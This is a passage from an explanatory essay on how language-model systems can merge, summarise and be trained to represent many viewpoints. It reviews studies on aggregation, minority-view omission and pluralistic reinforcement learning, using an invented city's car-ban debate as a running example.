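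Community models can also take up little storage. Those in Modular Pluralism use low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra ones. A developer can store one copy of Mistral-7B and a small file for each community. They can add a community by training another set of extra weights and remove one by deleting its file.

Data is the larger obstacle, because CommunityLM used about 100 million words from each party, and few communities have written that much in a form researchers can collect and attribute to them. A developer would do well to first try a diversity prompt, which did better in the health tests, or to pool several general models, which the combined scores in OvertonBench suggest may help.

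Community models seem most worthwhile for a large group that writes a great deal, has arguments that general models tend to miss, and matters for many questions. The care workers in the invented city might have written only a few hundred messages about the car plan. These are far too few to train a model to represent their views, but they could all fit in the main model's prompt.

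## How can many views be merged into one answer without losing some?

These methods all produce separate texts, such as a care worker's message, a letter found by a search, a persona's answer or a community model's comment. An aggregator (a model or procedure) merges them into the one answer people read. It can drop a view, blend it with a similar one, or attribute it to people who don't hold it, so a text can be in a model's prompt and still have no effect on the answer. In Modular Pluralism, only about half of the community models' comments were reflected in the final answer.

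### How a charge on drivers can disappear

Suppose two of the texts about the car plan are "Close the centre, but let disabled people and delivery drivers in" and "Don't ban anyone. Charge drivers ten euros, and the people who really need to drive will pay."

The aggregator might note the first as "fewer cars, with access for those who need it" and the second as "fewer cars, but people who need to drive still can". The notes look like the same view, so it merges them. It then needs a concrete example for the answer and picks exemptions, which are more common, writing "Many residents would close the centre, with exemptions for people who need to drive." The answer leaves out the charge, even though none of these steps is a gross error.

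If the other views are kept, coverage falls from 5/5 to 4/5. Validity remains perfect at 4/4, so it doesn't reveal the loss. The error is more serious if the answer also reports levels of support. In the invented city's poll, 45 per cent want to close the centre, with or without exemptions. If the aggregator also counts the 25 per cent who want a charge as supporting closure, the figure rises to 70 per cent, and closure appears to have a large majority when most people don't support it.

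### Merging in one step or several

The simplest procedure is to put every text into one prompt and ask for a summary. The model then determines what counts as a view, which views are the same and how much space each gets, but leaves no record of these choices. A longer procedure makes each choice in a separate step.

1. A model reads each text on its own and extracts its claims, recording the position, the reason, and whose view it is.
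2. A program removes duplicates, so that a letter printed in two newspapers counts once.
3. A clustering program or a model groups the claims that express the same viewpoint.
4. A model writes one passage per cluster.
5. Another model checks the draft against the list of clusters, and the writer adds whatever is missing.

Each claim keeps a label throughout that records its source and whether the author holds the view or only reports it. Otherwise the answer may describe a shopkeeper who writes "cyclists keep telling us that trade will improve" as expecting trade to improve. The label should also prevent the answer from presenting a persona's opinion as a real resident's.

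Extraction can lose views too. Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, used a similar procedure to build a dataset of news articles. In a trial with twelve questions, the approach they chose found only 64.6 per cent of the answers in the articles. They preferred it to a more precise one because it's easier to filter out a bad answer than to recover a missing one. That seems a good rule for opinions as well. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) also works in two steps, selecting key points and then having a model rewrite them as a summary.

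*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) compares merging in one step with clustering first fairly directly. The comparison used three sets of 80 drug reviews and one set of comments by 41 people on improving the city of Bowling Green, Kentucky. In the one-step version, GPT-4o received all the texts and wrote a set of opinions in proportion to their support. In the other version, a program clustered the texts by their embeddings, and GPT-4o wrote a statement for each cluster, with a word limit that depended on the cluster's size. The statements totalled about 160 words in each version. GPT-4o, with a different prompt, then estimated from 1 to 6 how well each person's assigned statement suited them.

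| Texts | All in one prompt | Clustered first |
|---|---|---|
| Birth control, all ratings equally common | 2.76 | 3.14 |
| Birth control, extreme and middle ratings only | 3.10 | 3.28 |
| Obesity drug | 2.75 | 3.02 |
| Improving the city | 3.06 | 2.79 |

Clustering did better on the drug reviews and worse on the city comments, which are closest to the car question. The comparison somewhat favours the one-step version, because Boehmer and colleagues assigned people to its statements in the way that maximised these same scores. A bigger problem is that no real reviewer or resident rated anything. On the obesity reviews, GPT-4o scored 3.15 when it received only the topic and no reviews, higher than either version in the table. It may have predicted the range of opinion well, or the judge may give higher scores to text written by the same model.

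None of these studies tests the checking step by itself. Its weak point is probably the judge, since one as lenient as Mundada and colleagues' could accept a sentence about exemptions as covering the charge. To prevent this, the checker could require a separate passage for each cluster. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* uses this one-to-one matching in its training reward. A sentence that mentions "exemptions or charges" would then count for only one of the two clusters, and the writer would have to give the other its own sentence and reason.

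### How much do summaries leave out?

Huang and colleagues built DiverseSumm, a dataset of 245 news stories with ten articles each. For each story, it lists questions that the articles answer differently, such as what insulin prices mean for the healthcare system, along with the answers. Human annotators checked the list. Each story has about 2.5 questions, and each question has about 3.4 groups of answers.

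Human raters then judged summaries by four models. GPT-4's summaries covered 36.6 per cent of the answers and GPT-3.5's covered 35.7 per cent. The raters judged 95.6 and 98.4 per cent of the sentences in these summaries, respectively, to be faithful to the articles. A summary can therefore be almost entirely accurate and still leave out nearly two thirds of what the sources disagree about, and checking each sentence against its source won't reveal the omissions.

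Answers that appeared in more articles were more likely to reach the summary. The list leaves out some rare concerns because it includes only questions that at least 30 per cent of the sources answered, so coverage of unusual views may be even lower than these figures suggest. However, GPT-4 could not process ten full articles at the time and worked from five sentences per article, so some answers may have been lost before it wrote the summary. Current models can read all ten articles at once, so the figures are best read as a record of how earlier models performed.

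Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives*, asked a different question, which is whether each group gets its share of the summary. They tested nine models on six collections of texts, including product reviews, tweets about the 2016 US election and transcripts of debates. A summary counts as unfair if, for any group *v*,

p_y(v) < τ · p_x(v)

where p_x(v) is the group's share of the source texts, p_y(v) is its share of the summary, and τ is a tolerance, usually 0.8. If shopkeepers wrote 20 per cent of the texts about the car plan, at least 16 per cent of the summary would have to come from them.

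By this standard, 39 per cent of GPT-4's summaries of restaurant reviews were unfair, as were 75 per cent for product reviews and 80 per cent for election tweets. The test is strict when there are many groups, because one shortfall is enough to fail. Even so, the election tweets fell into only three groups (pro-Republican, pro-Democratic and neutral), and the average shortfall was 7.0 percentage points per group. Over the three groups, that adds up to roughly a fifth of a typical summary going to groups that already had their share.

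Zhang and colleagues also found that human-written summaries of reviews were often unfair, and they describe them as worse than GPT-3.5's. Two of their three ways of measuring a group's share support this comparison, but on the third the human summaries did slightly better for both products and restaurants. That third measure is the one they report as correlating with human judgements, at about 0.91.

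Adding a definition of fairness to the prompt slightly reduced the share of unfair summaries from GPT-3.5, from 72.7 to 67.0 per cent for the election tweets but only from 21.80 to 21.73 per cent for the restaurant reviews. Asking for three sentences gave fairer summaries than asking for one or five.

Giving each group a fair share of a summary is different from covering every view. A summary could mention all five positions on the car plan but give shopkeepers too few words. It could also leave out those who expect to gain from the closure, even if shopkeepers get their full share. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting τ to 0 when a group only needs to appear, but a summary that omits the group would then pass, because the group's share of 0 is not less than τ. Any small positive value would fix this.

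### Do newer models still lose minority views?

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, on summarizing the opinions of people in the United States. To score the summaries, the researchers trained a small model on 3,600 sets of human ratings and tested it on another 900. This model takes one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts how well the summary represents that opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

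For two of the questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, the models summarised 1,000 opinions at once. Every model's summaries were worse at representing participants who thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. A gap of 0.08 corresponds to about 0.6 of a point on the raters' five-point scale, given how the researchers converted the ratings.

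The researchers also used embeddings to find opinions with unusual content, such as the claim that tariffs restart useful conversations about race. The average gap for these opinions was 0.03 on the tariff question and 0.04 on the other question. For randomly chosen groups of the same size, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the minority doesn't explain the result.

The scoring model might explain part of this pattern, though. Its scores correlate with human ratings at only about 0.48. Many participants who felt they were in a minority wrote things like "I'm not sure", and the model may give vague opinions low scores whatever the summary contains. Still, the pattern matches the older finding that rare answers disappear first, and suggests that better models have not removed the problem.

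The summaries' overall scores rose as the number of opinions grew from 10 to about 100, then levelled off. This is some reason to merge a large collection in stages and keep the list of clusters from each stage.

Larger models may not treat the sides more evenly. Huang and colleagues found that larger versions of Llama 2 covered more of the differing answers. But in *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of political news summaries, the largest Llama 3 model scored worse than the smallest on a measure of political bias (0.613 versus 0.569, where lower is better).

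The order of the texts seems to matter less than it used to. In DiverseSumm, the more faithful models drew mostly on the first and last articles and neglected those in the middle. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes earlier work in which summaries of tweets favoured whichever dialect group came first. The 2025 study of deliberations found no meaningful effect of order. *When Bigger Isn't Better* compared summaries made with a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning article first, and their word-overlap scores typically changed by less than 0.02. Those scores could easily stay almost the same when the stance changes, because "the city should charge drivers" and "the city should not charge drivers" share almost all their words. Merging the texts a second time in a shuffled order is an easy precaution.

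### When one side speaks twice

Suppose half of a city's residents support a closure and half oppose it. A developer has two community models trained on supporters' posts and one trained on opponents'. If the aggregator gives the three models equal weight, supporters get two thirds of the influence despite being only half of the residents. A campaign that publishes its arguments on ten websites gains influence in the same way. In MoDS, for example, it would get ten speakers.

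If the groups are known, the solution is to divide each group's weight among its sources:

w = s / m

where *s* is the group's share of the population and *m* is the number of sources that represent it. The two supporting models would get a quarter each and the opposing model a half. This restores the balance in a system that averages probabilities. A model writing prose doesn't follow weights so exactly, and it may treat a point that appears twice in its prompt as more important. Removing the duplicates first is therefore safer.

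Programs usually detect duplicates by checking whether the similarity between two texts' embeddings exceeds a threshold. Suppose "let disabled drivers in" and "exempt people with disabilities" have a similarity of 0.93, while each has a similarity of 0.78 to the charge. A threshold of 0.9 would merge the two wordings and keep the charge separate, while a threshold of 0.75 would merge all three. Schaeffer and colleagues' results on embeddings suggest that merging distinct views in this way is a real danger.

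Even a sensible threshold can let different views into the same cluster if the program joins texts in chains. Suppose someone writes "sell permits to people who need to drive", which has a similarity of 0.86 to the exemptions and 0.87 to the charge. With a threshold of 0.85, a program that puts any two similar texts in the same cluster would link the exemptions to the permits and the permits to the charge. The exemptions and the charge would then share a cluster, although their similarity to each other is well below the threshold.

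Mistakes like these mostly hurt small groups. If 30 texts favour exemptions and one favours a charge, a wrong merger leaves the exemptions intact and removes the charge from the answer. As a second check, an entailment model could treat two claims as duplicates only if each implies the other. "Charge every driver ten euros" doesn't imply "exempt disabled people", so the two would stay separate. The program should also count how many independent people hold the view in each cluster, because removing duplicates otherwise hides which views are common and which are rare.

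### Choosing a short list that large groups accept

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) treats merging as an election in which the candidates are all the statements that anyone could write. Its method produces a list of *k* statements for *n* people. It uses a language model to estimate how highly a particular person would rate a particular statement, and to generate a statement that a given number of people in a group would all rate as highly as possible.

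With 100 people and 5 statements, each statement stands for 100/5 = 20 people. The method works like this:

1. The model writes a statement that makes the twentieth-highest rating among the 100 people as high as possible.
2. The program assigns this statement to the 20 people who rate it highest, and sets them aside.
3. It repeats both steps with the remaining 80 people, then 60, 40 and 20.

The resulting list satisfies a condition called balanced justified representation. A list violates it if, for some statement α and rating θ, a group of at least n/k people would all rate α at θ or higher but all rate their own assigned statements below θ.

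Suppose 20 shopkeepers would all give "keep access for the sake of the shops" a 6, the highest rating. At the start of the first round in which the program sets any of them aside, all 20 are still available, so the model could write their statement, which would have a twentieth-highest rating of 6. The statement it does write must be at least as good by that measure, so everyone assigned to it, including at least one shopkeeper, rates it 6.

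The guarantee therefore protects at least one member of the group. If the 20 shopkeepers think exactly alike, that statement suits them all, and each would give it a 6. If they agree about shops but differ on other things, up to 19 of them could get a worse statement without violating the condition.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this the only method so far with verifiable guarantees of representation. But the guarantee requires the model to answer both kinds of request perfectly and to consider enough people at once. With 100 people and 5 statements, no method can guarantee the result if each request to write a statement can cover only 16 people, however many requests are made. If people's preferences have some structure, which is likely in practice, random samples give the guarantee with high probability, and the sample size doesn't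 have to grow with the population.

Boehmer and colleagues worked out what happens when the model makes mistakes. If its predicted ratings are off by at most one point, a version of the method can leave a group with statements up to two points worse than the group is entitled to. If the statements it writes attract only 80 per cent as many supporters as the best statement would, a group needs 25 people instead of 20. These results depend on the largest error. Fish and colleagues found an average error of 0.93 points on their seven-point scale, so some errors were larger than one point.

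For a later version of the paper, the researchers tried the method on abortion policy in August 2024. GPT-4o had trouble finding people who could agree on a statement, but it wrote good statements for groups that a clustering program had already found. The system produced five statements from the views of 100 US residents. A new sample of 100 residents rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each one to maximize the average rating. Of these 100 people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

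A single prompt that gave GPT-4o all the original answers and asked for five statements did nearly as well, with 78 people in the top two categories and three below "well". The more elaborate method did modestly better in this trial, but its main advantage is that we can state what it is supposed to guarantee.

### Which views does a short list omit?

Three of the five statements on abortion supported legal access, one opposed it, possibly with exceptions, and one expressed discomfort but accepted abortion in cases of hardship. None called for a ban in all cases. Five people in the second sample would have given such a statement the highest rating and rated their own statement lower, but that is well short of 20, so the list didn't violate the condition. The list from the single prompt had included a total ban, so the list with the better ratings covered less of the range in this respect.

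The same would probably happen to the objection from freedom. In the invented city's poll, 30 of every 100 residents want exemptions, 25 a charge, 20 continued access, 15 complete closure and 10 no interference. The first three statements might each represent 20 people from one of the three largest groups. That leaves 10 people who want exemptions, 5 who want a charge, 15 who want complete closure and 10 who want no interference. The fourth statement might represent the 15 who want closure and 5 of those who want exemptions. The last one has to satisfy the 10 who want no interference and 10 others who would accept some restrictions, so it could easily become something like "the city should be careful about limiting people's choices".

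A group that makes up a share *s* of the population has a claim to representation only if the list has at least 1/*s* statements. The 10 objectors of the 100 residents would need a list of at least 10 statements, and a single care worker would need at least 100.

Boehmer and colleagues reduce this problem by limiting the total number of words instead of the number of statements. With 200 words for 100 residents, each resident controls two words. "The city has no business telling people how to travel" has ten words, so five residents are enough to include it, and the ten objectors can do so. In their tests, this version scored higher than both clustering and the single prompt on all four sets of texts, again with GPT-4o as the judge. For 80 people or fewer, it took 31 to 65 minutes and at least 9.6 million input tokens, which might be acceptable for a public consultation but not for a chatbot's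 reply.

Under the word limit, each view still gets space in proportion to its support. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, the nine get 90 per cent of the words. This avoids false balance, but it leaves the care worker with two words out of 200. An answer meant to cover the whole range has to give her view a full sentence, and it can say that few people raised the view to avoid overstating its support.

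## Can a model be trained to give the range of views unprompted?

The other methods require someone to ask for the range of views or run a system that collects and merges them. Most residents who ask a chatbot about the car plan will do neither. Ordinary alignment doesn't reliably help them, because the "both" answers that Lake and colleagues found can be vague.

Few researchers have trained a model specifically to give the range of views unprompted. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a review from May 2026, lists only prompting and the merging of several generated perspectives as methods for Overton pluralism. Fu, Son and Bogunovic tried reinforcement learning in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. Their six-step method, OP-GRPO, builds on group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several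 answers to the same question and learns from how they compare.

1. Remove duplicates from lists of views on many situations.
2. Train an embedding model to recognise when two sentences express the same view.
3. Train the language model to imitate example answers that contain several views.
4. Have the language model write a group of answers to each question.
5. Match the views in each answer to those on the list, and calculate a reward.
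6. Make answers that beat their group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

### Preparing the lists

The lists come from ValuePrism, whose values, rights and duties often overlap. On the car question, "safety", "the right to safe streets" and "the duty to protect pedestrians" could be separate entries, so a model could earn credit three times for one viewpoint.

To remove duplicates from the lists, a program flagged pairs of entries whose embedding similarity was above 0.65. Qwen3-14B judged each flagged pair three times, and the program removed one entry if Qwen3-14B judged at least twice that the two meant the same. Of the 31,028 situations, 16,123 had at least one duplicate. Fu and colleagues dropped situations with only one or two entries left. Where three or four remained, Qwen3-14B wrote enough new entries to make five, and people reviewed the new entries. The share of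 situations without duplicates rose from 48.0 to 90.8 per cent.

The embedding model then learned from 15,328 sets of three sentences, each containing a view, a rewording of it and a different view. In the car case, these might be "let disabled drivers in", "exempt people with disabilities" and "charge every driver". Training moves the embeddings of the first two closer together and the third further away. This helps separate different views on the same topic, which ordinary embeddings tend not to distinguish.

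In a test of matching paraphrased views to the originals, the trained model got every match right in 94.4 per cent of cases, compared with 90.9 per cent without the extra training and 81.6 per cent for Qwen3-8B used as a judge. The 94.4 per cent figure is probably slightly too high, because Fu and colleagues seem to have chosen the similarity threshold on the same test. Paraphrases of listed views are probably also easier to match than views that a model puts in its own words.

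### Matching and rewarding the views

Before reinforcement learning, the language model imitates 16,000 example answers that Qwen3-14B wrote from the cleaned lists. Each answer contains a list in which every line names and explains a perspective, followed by a prose summary for the user.

The model then writes a group of answers for each of 12,000 situations. For each answer, a program first masks words that come from the question, such as "city" and "cars", so that they don't make unrelated views look similar. It then compares every view in the list part with every view in the reference set. It takes the most similar pair, accepts it if the similarity is at least 0.70, removes both views and repeats with the rest. This one-to-one matching stops two wordings of the exemptions from both matching the same reference view.

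It can still produce errors. Once the first wording is matched to the exemptions, the closest remaining reference for the second wording may be the charge. If their similarity is above 0.70 (it was 0.78 in the earlier example), the answer gets credit for a charge it never mentions.

The reward for an answer *a* is

R(a) = 1.5 · r_cov(a) + 0.3 · r_uniq(a) + R_fmt(a)

where r_cov is the share of the reference set that the answer matches, r_uniq is the share of the answer's views that are distinct from one another, and R_fmt is a reward of up to 0.2 for following the format.

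In the actual training, Fu and colleagues replaced the first two terms with steps for stability. An answer that matches anything earns at least 0.3 for coverage, plus another 0.3 at each of 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent coverage, up to a maximum of 1.5. Distinctness earns 0.3 if every view is distinct, 0.2 if more than 80 per cent are, 0.1 if more than 60 per cent are, and otherwise nothing.

Suppose the reference set for the car question is the invented city's five viewpoints, and the model writes four answers that all get full marks for format. The training signal is the advantage, which is an answer's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. With the stepped rewards, the average is 1.65 and the standard deviation is about 0.38.

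| Views in the answer | Coverage | Distinctness | Reward by the formula | Reward with steps | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 5/5 | 5/5 | 2.00 | 2.0 | 0.93 |
| All except the objection from freedom | 4/5 | 4/4 | 1.70 | 2.0 | 0.93 |
| Closure, continued access, and exemptions in two wordings | 3/5 | 3/4 | 1.33 | 1.5 | −0.40 |
| Exemptions only | 1/5 | 1/1 | 0.80 | 1.1 | −1.46 |

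Training makes the first two answers more likely and the last two less likely. It also applies the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The formula gives the complete answer a higher reward than the one without the objection from freedom, but the stepped version gives both the same reward. A model that gives the other four views gets no extra reward for adding the fifth, and with ten views in the reference set it can leave out any two without losing reward. The views it leaves out will probably be the less common ones, as they were in the essays that Kim and colleagues studied.

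Reinforcement learning can also reward only the views that appear in the model's own answers. If none of the answers in a group mentions freedom, none can earn a reward for it. The example answers are important because they can introduce views that the model would otherwise seldom write.

No part of the reward measures validity. Adding a proposal to move the big shops to the edge of the city would not change the complete answer's coverage or distinctness, even if no resident wanted this.

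### How well do the trained models do?

Fu and colleagues ran two tests of coverage. The first uses 2,000 situations from the cleaned ValuePrism lists. An entailment model estimates how likely an answer is to imply the listed views, and the score is the average probability on a scale from 0 to 100. The second uses the 60 questions from OvertonBench, with a judge model in place of the participants. "Prompted" in the table means the prompt explicitly asked for multiple perspectives.

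| System | ValuePrism entailment test | OvertonBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompted | 24.1 | 0.295 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 43.9 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, prompted | 21.2 | 0.394 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, trained | 45.6 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 34.0 | 0.421 |
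| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Modular Pluralism, newer run | 39.2 | 0.389 |

On the entailment test, even the smallest trained model, with 1.5 billion parameters, beats GPT-5.4. Longer answers don't seem to explain this. The summaries from the three smaller trained models averaged 314 to 349 tokens, compared with 784 for Modular Pluralism and 897 for GPT-OSS-20B, although these counts leave out the lists that the trained models write first.

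The comparison with GPT-5.4 is not quite fair, though, because the trained models had learned from lists in the same collection, with the same mixture of values, rights and duties. GPT-5.4 was prompted for viewpoints "such as historical, technical, ethical, social, economic, and future-oriented" ones. On the car question, this would encourage a paragraph on the history of pedestrian zones, which no list of values would contain. Prompting it for the positions people hold and their reasons might have narrowed the gap.

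The trained Qwen3-8B's lead over Modular Pluralism also depends on the number of reference views. It is 15.1 points with five views but only 4.0 with ten. Fu and colleagues repeated the test for the three smaller models with other entailment models and concluded that the trained models did better throughout. With one of those entailment models, however, two of the three trained models scored lower than Modular Pluralism when there were ten reference views. They scored 24.0 and 25.8, compared with 26.0 for Modular Pluralism, and the third scored 27.1.

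GPT-5.4 scores highest on the OvertonBench questions, but its lead of 0.013 over the trained Qwen3-8B is too small to mean much, since going from no coverage to full coverage on one of the 60 questions would add 0.017. Training helped less on OvertonBench than on the entailment test. Compared with prompting, it raised Qwen3-8B's score by 73 per cent on the entailment test and 27 per cent on OvertonBench. Llama 3.2's score more than doubled on the entailment test but rose by 8 per cent on OvertonBench. Training therefore seems to help on unfamiliar questions, but much of the improvement on the entailment test probably comes from learning what ValuePrism's lists look like.

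These scores aren't comparable with the 0.35 to 0.41 that Poole-Dayan and colleagues got from participants' ratings of whole answers. Fu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to predict ratings, and altered its prompt so that it judged whether an answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the participant's view. Their aim of not favouring answers that take the participant's side is sensible, but any answer that lists many views can meet the new criterion more easily, and they report no check of the altered judge against human ratings.

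The trained models also had a little encouragement to give a range of views, because their prompt was "Provide a structured comprehensive analysis and your opinions on this topic", followed by the situation. Scores stayed stable with three other prompts, but these also asked for an explanation or a set of arguments. A resident is more likely to type a plain question such as "Should the city close the centre to cars?"

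### Changing the reward

Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with different weights for coverage and distinctness. The table shows the entailment score and the percentage of distinct views in the answers, for situations with five and ten reference views.

| Coverage weight : distinctness weight | Entailment, 5 views | Entailment, 10 views | Distinct, 5 views | Distinct, 10 views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
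| 1:0 | 53.9 | 42.1 | 91.4 | 89.8 |
| 5:1 (used in the main tests) | 54.6 | 42.3 | 97.7 | 98.0 |
| 3:1 | 48.8 | 37.1 | 98.5 | 98.7 |
| 1:1 | 43.7 | 32.0 | 99.0 | 99.2 |

Without a reward for distinctness, coverage stayed about the same, but the answers kept getting longer as training went on. This is expected, because a reward for coverage alone never penalises an extra line. With the distinctness reward, the length levelled off.

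Putting too much weight on distinctness reduced coverage by about ten points, probably because an answer with only one view always gets a perfect distinctness score. The safest way to earn that part of the reward is therefore to list fewer views.

The accuracy of the matching mattered even more. With five reference views, the entailment score fell from 54.6 to 39.4 without one-to-one matching, to 42.0 without the specially trained embedding model, and to 30.1 without either. Training with an inaccurate measure of coverage can therefore do worse than simply prompting the same model for multiple perspectives, which scored 33.2.

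### Whose views does the model learn?

A model wrote the entries that Fu and colleagues call "human reference perspectives", and people only reviewed them. Qwen3-14B added about 4,000 more during the cleaning. A high score on the first test therefore means that the trained model can reproduce the perspectives another model generated, minus the bad entries that people removed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the lists may favour the values of majority groups. If the list for the car question has no entry for freedom from interference, the training can't reward a model for including it.

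No term in the reward measures fidelity either, and the published examples show why this matters. For the situation of stealing from a corrupt government to return the money to the people it robbed, the trained model lists thirteen perspectives, including that the theft might invade the privacy of officials or citizens. Few opponents of the theft seem likely to give this reason. "Rule of law" and "duty to uphold the law" are listed separately, although they make much the same point. The entries are considerations for or against the theft, and the answer omits who holds them and what someone who weighed them all would do.

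The summary can also leave out views that are in the list. In this example, the list includes equality, because returning the money may reduce economic inequality, but the summary doesn't mention it. The coverage reward depends only on the list, and the format reward gives at most 0.05 for repeating the names of the perspectives in the summary. However, in tests on successive versions of Qwen2.5-3B, the summaries improved along with the lists, so most of what the model learns seems to carry over to the summaries.

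A model that gives the range of views unprompted also has to leave it out when a single answer or viewpoint is appropriate. The reported tests contain few questions with a settled answer, so they don't show whether the trained models would present several perspectives on whether vaccines cause autism. They also don't measure whether a model can still argue only one side, such as the shopkeepers', when asked.

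### People can choose only from the answers they see

Training on people's preferences among answers can miss views that none of the answers express. Developers usually collect these preferences by sampling up to four answers to a prompt from one or more models and having a person pick the best. If all four answers to the car question recommend exemptions, a care worker who wants something else can't express her view, however many care workers take part.

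*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by surveying 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. One was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3, and the other three were selected to differ in values. For some prompts, one of the three emphasised tradition and religion, one was secular and one was balanced. For others, the three differed in how much they emphasised economic and physical security ("survival" values) or individual autonomy ("self-expression").

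People's choices varied widely in every country. Zhang and colleagues then had 21 models answer the same prompts, and nearly all the models' English answers leaned towards secular and self-expression values. Only 41 per cent of people had preferences within the range of the models' answers, meaning they scored at least as high as the lowest-scoring model on both scales.

The researchers first sampled four answers at a time from a model in the usual way. At least one answer expressed traditional values in 15 per cent of the sets, and at least one expressed survival values in 30 per cent. When they instead told the model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" in a single reply, the figures rose to 60 and 53 per cent. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. It is essentially the earlier list prompt,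 used here to create training data.

To find out whether this affects what a model can learn, Zhang and colleagues tried to train two Llama models towards each of the four values. A judge model picked the candidate answer that best matched the chosen value, and the researchers trained the Llama models on those picks using three standard methods. With candidates sampled in the usual way, the trained models beat the originals about as often as expected by chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. With the varied candidates from one model, they won about 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Because the same judge model also scored the results, they show that the trained models learned to produce answers it would pick, but not that people with traditional values, for example, would recognise those values in the answers.

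The researchers used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how opinions differ on each one. In 44 per cent of comparisons, people also explained their choice, which could help a model learn the reasons behind a preference.

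The dataset is mainly useful for steerable and distributional pluralism. A developer could use it to adapt a model to a particular group's preferences or to estimate how common each preference is. A model trained to give the most popular of the four answers would still give only one view.

### Training a model to match how often people hold each view

Other recent training methods target the distribution of answers. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) collected more than 90 tasks with many valid answers, including surveys, poems and draws from random distributions. Each training text describes a task and then gives a series of answers from the same source, often one person. The model learns to predict the answers but not the description. When it predicts the first answer, it has only the description to go on, so it does best by giving each possible answer a probability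 that matches how often people give it. For later answers, it can also use the earlier ones. The method therefore trains for both distributional pluralism and steerability from examples.

The table gives averages over three model families for tasks that weren't in the training data. The distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target distribution, so lower is better. The last column gives the number of different valid answers among 100 samples on tasks where a program can check validity.

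| Version | Distance from the target | Different valid answers per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.083 | 5.8 |
| Standard aligned | 0.228 | 11.7 |
| Spectrum Tuning | 0.069 | 36.7 |

The base models gave few valid answers because they often failed to follow the description, while the aligned models repeated themselves. Spectrum Tuning avoided both problems fairly well, but had a smaller effect on steerability. On questions with fixed options, the tuned model predicted individual people's answers more accurately than the base model in 3 of 15 comparisons, about as accurately in 10, and less accurately in 2.

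Each answer would still give only one position, but the greater variety could help when a program samples many answers and groups them. The test with checkable answers doesn't show that the model would produce more viewpoints on a policy. The models are also weaker assistants than standard aligned ones and often fail to follow length instructions.

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) also trains models towards the distribution of people's values, using survey data for each question. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, let the developer set the target. In their method, stance-distribution matching, a judge model identifies the stance of each answer. Training then maximises the usual reward while keeping each stance's share of answers close to the target. In the car case, a developer could use the invented city's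 poll results as the target. In experiments, the method raised the reward on one value dimension while bringing the stances on another closer to their target.

In the same study, Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 without such a target, to favour one side of a cultural divide, such as individualism over collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they also became worse at taking the other side when told to, mostly because they could no longer recognise which answer belonged to it. Further training on recognition alone restored much of this ability, mostly without changing which side they chose by default. A developer could therefore test a model's ability to recognise each view, and retrain it if necessary, separately from its default answers.
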